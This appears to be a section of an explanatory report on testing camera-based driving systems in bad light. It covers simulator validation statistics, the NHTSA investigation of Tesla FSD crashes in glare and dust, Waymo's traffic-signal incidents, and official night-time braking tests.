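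The study should then report all four counts of passes and failures, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues recommend, not just the share that agree. It should report them separately for each lighting condition. If only 10 of the 100 scenarios in the earlier example took place at night, and these included all six cases of false confidence, the simulator would be wrong about most of the night drives but still agree with reality 84 per cent of the time overall. Ten night drives are also too few to establish a low error rate, for the reasons given in the previous section.

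On a closed track, testers can set the traffic light and repeat each colour by day, against a low sun and at night. They should record the colour the system reported, when the car began to brake and whether it stopped before the line. If the simulator and track results differ, these records show whether the difference began in the image, the recognition or the driving.

Developers often use simulators to choose between versions of a system, so a study should test several systems and compare how they rank in simulation and on the track. The ranking can also depend on which score is used. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, a system called BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest driving score but was the worst of the driving systems at deciding whether to stop or continue. It never stopped at a gap that was too narrow for it.

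Paired runs have a further use, because they can make a small number of real drives more informative. *Sim2Val* (2025) does this with a statistical method called control variates. In its simplest form, the estimate is

real average + *b* × (simulated average over all scenarios − simulated average over the paired scenarios)

If the paired scenarios are unusually hard, their simulated scores will be lower than usual, and the second term corrects for this. The factor *b* depends on how strongly the two sets of scores are correlated. With a very large number of simulated runs, 100 real drives give an estimate as precise as about 526 real drives without simulation if the correlation is 0.9, but only about 110 if it is 0.3. A correlation measured in daylight may not hold after dark, so testers would need enough real night drives to measure it again.

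## What have road incidents and official tests shown?

Few developers publish paired simulated and real-road drives, so most public evidence on how driving vision handles bad light in traffic comes from crashes. The largest case is a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes using only cameras. The driver must keep watching the road.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

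The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD switched on had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone.

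| Date | Step | Crashes listed | Vehicles covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Preliminary evaluation | 4 | 2,410,002 |
| March 2026 | Engineering analysis | 9, with 6 more to examine | 3,203,754 |
| July 2026 | Information request to Tesla | 9 | – |

The last column estimates how many Teslas have FSD, not how many have a fault. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or presses for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*.

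In 2024, NHTSA described the alleged defect as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026, it described it as a failure of "degradation detection", the system's check on whether its cameras still have a clear enough view. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the NHTSA summary that closed the first stage, reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In the additional crashes identified through Tesla's answers, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

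There may have been more than nine such crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying them uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the car can deal with itself, such as ordinary darkness (with headlamps), ordinary rain (with wipers) and some light sources (with exposure compensation). The case is therefore mainly about glare and airborne particles, and provides little evidence about normal night driving. NHTSA does not report a misread traffic light in any of the nine crashes.

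### Why a late warning is a separate failure

When a car's cameras cannot see the road, the driver can still avoid a crash if they learn of the problem in time. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary vehicle that its cameras have missed. The driver, who is relying on the system, takes 2.5 seconds to react to an alert and then brakes hard at 6 m/s². The car travels 69 metres before the driver brakes and another 64 metres before it stops.

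| Alert, in seconds before the car would reach the obstacle | Distance left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 m | Impact at 100 km/h |
| 3 | 83 m | Impact at about 89 km/h |
| 4 | 111 m | Impact at about 59 km/h |
| 5 | 139 m | Stops with 5 m to spare |

The cameras are equally blind in all four rows. The car's log would still record an alert two seconds before the obstacle as a successful detection of glare, although the driver would hit the obstacle before touching the brake. Counting alerts is therefore a poor way to judge degradation detection, and the time between the alert and the danger matters more.

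Much of NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July with 24 numbered requests, concerns timing. NHTSA asks how long FSD takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. It also asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and direct sun. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD had met conditions it could not handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

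NHTSA also asks what FSD uses to assess the quality of its view, and gives confidence scores and sensor monitoring as examples. The laboratory results in earlier sections give reason to distrust confidence scores for this, because several models' scores stayed almost as high in glare or darkness as in good light while their accuracy fell. A check based on the image itself, such as the share of clipped pixels or a loss of contrast across the frame, does not depend on the detector's confidence.

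However, a more sensitive check also raises more false alerts. In an invented example, the cameras are badly impaired for 100 of 100,000 minutes of driving. A check that catches 90 of those minutes and wrongly raises an alert in 1 per cent of the others produces 90 true alerts and 999 false ones. Drivers would soon learn to ignore it. A stricter threshold might cut the false alerts to 100 but catch only 60 of the 100 impaired minutes.

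In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any study of how the change affected drivers. It has also requested the counts of correct, false and missed detections for two versions of Tesla's detection check, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and an account of any trade-offs Tesla made to reduce false braking. Outsiders could judge the system with those counts and the timings, but neither is public.

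A less noticeable alert can also delay the driver's response, even if the software issues it just as early. A driver looking at the road may not see a yellow message on the central screen for several seconds. In the table above, a one-second delay turns a stop into an impact at 59 km/h.

### Three crashes out of nine

On 27 June 2024, Tesla submitted its report on the fatal crash of November 2023. The next day, it began developing an update to degradation detection. Tesla later analysed the nine crashes and concluded that the update "may have affected" three of them if the cars had had it at the time.

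Neither the company nor the regulator has published the reason for the other six crashes. The updated check may still have failed to recognise the glare or dust, or it may have recognised them too late to matter. Either would fit the second of NHTSA's March documents, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which extends the agency's concern to the system "as originally deployed and later updated". Affecting a crash also doesn't necessarily mean preventing it, since an alert that came a second earlier would count even if the car still hit something.

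The three-in-nine figure does not establish the update's success rate. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 70 per cent. The nine crashes are also a selected group, because the old system had already failed in each one. A fair evaluation would compare how often cars with and without the update warn their drivers in similar glare. In March, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or to which cars.

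Tesla's own analysis is mostly secret. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), dated 9 March, Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold marked data on eight reported incidents because publication would reveal details of its software, what the cars record and how it investigates crashes. Tesla may have a legitimate commercial interest in withholding the data, but without it outsiders cannot check the figure of three.

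The answers to the July letter were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 answers, including those on the crashes, the software changes and the design of the alerts. The timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published in October, lists no closure of the case. News coverage up to 5 December 2026 reports neither a closure nor a recall.

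### Tesla's position

Tesla argues that FSD is safer overall than a human driver. It also said on an investor call in April 2025 that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA has asked for a technical description of the capability, test results and a list of the cars that have it.

If the phrase means that the neural network receives the sensor's raw values, the idea has some merit. Raw values preserve differences in brightness that tone mapping compresses, and a network could use those differences to find a faint car in a bright haze. But raw values cannot undo clipping or light scattered in the lens, so "eliminates" is probably too strong.

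Tesla reports 6,006,200 miles per major collision with FSD engaged in North America, about nine times the 660,164 miles it gives for the average US driver. The FSD figure is about three times the 2,031,221 miles Tesla reports for its cars when driven manually with their safety features on. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) gives these figures and notes that nobody has audited them independently. Version 15, which reached its first customers in November 2026, has a new vision encoder. Tesla says it handles safety-critical cases 25 times better, but has not defined those cases or said what it compared.

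Even if the averages are right, they do not answer NHTSA's question. Suppose that cars cover 0.5 per cent of their miles in blinding glare, fog or dust, and that collisions are 20 times as frequent in those conditions. The overall collision rate would be only about 10 per cent higher than if visibility made no difference. Cars could therefore easily have a ninefold advantage on average and still have a serious weakness in glare.

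Tesla and NHTSA also count crashes differently. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's request covers the last 15 seconds. If FSD disengages ten seconds before a crash, only NHTSA's count includes it.

### Would radar have helped?

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Elon Musk, its chief executive, has argued that cameras and a neural network should be enough because people drive with eyes and a brain. He also said that once vision had become good, radar made the combined signal noisier. This second argument reflects a real problem. A radar with coarse resolution may pick up a strong echo from a bridge or a metal sign without showing whether the object is in the lane. A system that acts on these echoes will sometimes brake unnecessarily, while one that ignores them gains little from the radar.

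Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* makes the opposing case that radar and lidar work in conditions where cameras fail. This is largely right for radar, because its waves are millimetres long, far longer than a fog droplet is wide, and sunlight does not dazzle it. But it overstates lidar's ability, because lidar uses light, which fog and dust scatter. Electrek reports that Musk conceded in private messages that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but justified removing radar by saying no such radar existed. Electrek says such radars are now common.

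Radar is relevant to both failures in the investigation. It might have detected the vehicles ahead that FSD lost. It would also have given the car an independent check on its cameras, which a camera-only car can judge only from their own images. For example, a strong radar echo where the camera shows an empty lane is a sign that something is wrong with one of the sensors.

The published evidence does not show how many of the nine crashes radar would have prevented. Nobody has replayed them with radar data, because the software did not use any. In the RoboDriveVLM test described earlier, lidar and radar together greatly reduced the harm from overexposed images, but that test used a different system and recorded drives with artificially damaged data.

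Tesla may have better evidence. During the first stage of the investigation, it gave NHTSA an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to the redesign of degradation detection and to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. It has asked for the related messages and test records, and separately for any validation in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change. Electrek infers from the title that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting what cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess, but the contents are unpublished, and the title could be ironic or refer to one narrow case.

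Vehicles with more sensors still need a working self-check. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that in July 2026 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled more than a hundred of its vehicles, which carry radar and lidar as well as cameras, because they failed to identify smoke. One had driven into an active emergency scene.

### A dimmed red light in Dallas

Lamp colour was not the deciding factor in any of the cases above. The clearest incident involving a traffic light's appearance happened in Dallas in May 2026, when a driverless Waymo car entered a junction on Irving Boulevard against a red light and drove through moving traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo told FOX 4 that the light was "heavily dimmed" when viewed from the right-turn lane, and that the company was working on the problem (*Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*).

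A signal can easily look dim from one lane and bright from the next. Its lens and visor concentrate the light towards the drivers it is meant for, and some signals have louvres to hide them from neighbouring lanes. A lamp fault could also have been involved. In its short statement, Waymo did not specify the cause, or whether the software missed the signal, classified it as off or chose the wrong one. The statement does suggest that the software more likely failed to see a lit lamp at all than confused red with another colour.

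The witness who filmed the car said that it kept edging forward, as if unsure what to do, and then drove out. A car would behave roughly this way if it took the signal to be unlit and treated the junction as an all-way stop, as Texas law requires. This is only a guess from the car's movements. If it is right, the car followed a sensible rule, but one that depends on the crossing traffic stopping too, as it does when the whole junction is dark. The rule is dangerous when only one car detects the signal as dark, because the crossing drivers have a green light and do not expect anybody to pull out.

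One safeguard is to look for other evidence before treating a signal as dead. A second signal for the same movement may be easier to see, a lit signal on another approach shows that the junction has power, and a steady stream of cross traffic suggests that the cross street has a green light. The ATLAS system described earlier already combines the lights that control the same movement and treats an unknown state as red.

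### When every signal is dark

The opposite problem occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic signals across a large part of the city and Waymo cars stopped in the street. Engadget lists San Francisco among the cities where stationary robotaxis have caused congestion. Waymo said that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars also asked remote staff to confirm that the signal was out, and the requests came in faster than the staff could answer.

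By that account, the main fault lay in how the cars responded to dark signals, not in recognition. They could cope with one dark signal, but they handled each separately even though hundreds had the same cause. When a camera reports a signal as off, the signal may be dark or the camera may be wrong, and asking a person is a sound way to find out if this happens rarely. In a power cut it happens often, but the doubt is also easier to resolve, because dark signals at ten junctions in a row are very unlikely to be ten camera errors. Waymo said it would give its cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

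A car that becomes quicker to accept that a signal is dark still needs to be slow to do so in the Dallas situation. Testing it only at junctions with unlit signals would not show whether it mistakes lit signals for dark ones, so the test would also need lit signals that appear dim from the car's lane.

### Other red lights

Many reports of cars running red lights do not establish the cause. In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation of traffic violations by FSD. According to Digital Trends, it covers more than 50 reports and 2.88 million vehicles. Electrek (2026) reports that NHTSA has asked for a timeline of each incident, starting 30 seconds before the violation, along with the software version and any warnings to the driver.

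Those timelines could show whether the car misclassified a red light as yellow, used the signal for another lane, missed the signal, or recognised the red correctly but planned badly. Only the first is a colour error. Until NHTSA publishes its findings, the violations are not evidence that cameras confuse red with green. The same applies to the Waymo cars that passed school buses in Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing.

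In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car among cones, flares and emergency lights. The scene resembles the one in *PaniCar*, where flashing lights disrupted detection of the vehicle carrying them. The driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on, but they had not confirmed that FSD was active or what its cameras detected.

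### Official tests in the dark

Regulators test some driving vision systems at night, mainly on whether the car stops for pedestrians. In 2024, NHTSA issued the US rule on automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127. It applies to new cars and light trucks from September 2029, and Jalopnik still gave 2029 as the date in March 2026.

Under the 2024 text, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 50 mph (80 km/h) without help from the driver, and at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) when the driver also brakes. The car must also avoid a pedestrian dummy that crosses the road, stands in it or walks along it, at up to about 40 mph (65 km/h) depending on how the dummy moves. The pedestrian tests cover both daylight and darkness. Darkness means at most 0.2 lux, about the light of a full moon, so the car's headlamps provide nearly all the useful light.

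The rule defines daylight as at least 2,000 lux and excludes glare from a low sun, the condition that matters most in the Tesla case. Testers may not drive towards or away from the sun when it is less than 15° above the horizon and within 25° of the car's direction of travel. This makes results repeatable, since glare changes by the minute and with every cloud, but it also lets a car meet the standard without facing a low sun. The tests with a vehicle ahead take place only in daylight, whereas FSD lost track of vehicles ahead in glare and airborne obscurants.

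Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives cars star ratings for safety, added pedestrian tests in darkness in 2018. In the protocols used before the 2026 revision, street lamps lit the dummy crossing the road, while only the car's headlamps lit the one walking along it. The cars approached the crossing dummy at up to 60 km/h. The ratings are voluntary, so a car with a poor night score can still be sold.

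Unlike most of the studies in earlier sections, these tests are closed-loop and use real cameras, real darkness and a real car. But they measure emergency braking, so a good result does not show that an automated driving system would detect that its cameras were failing and warn the driver. NHTSA's braking rule does not test whether a system detects degraded sensing in glare.

China may go further with a mandatory standard for cars that drive themselves without constant supervision, which takes effect in July 2027. According to Digital Trends, it sets requirements for how these cars respond to hazards and calls for outside organisations to run confirmatory tests.

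Neither the American braking tests nor Euro NCAP's night pedestrian tests include a traffic light, so a car could pass them all even if its camera showed every red light as yellow.
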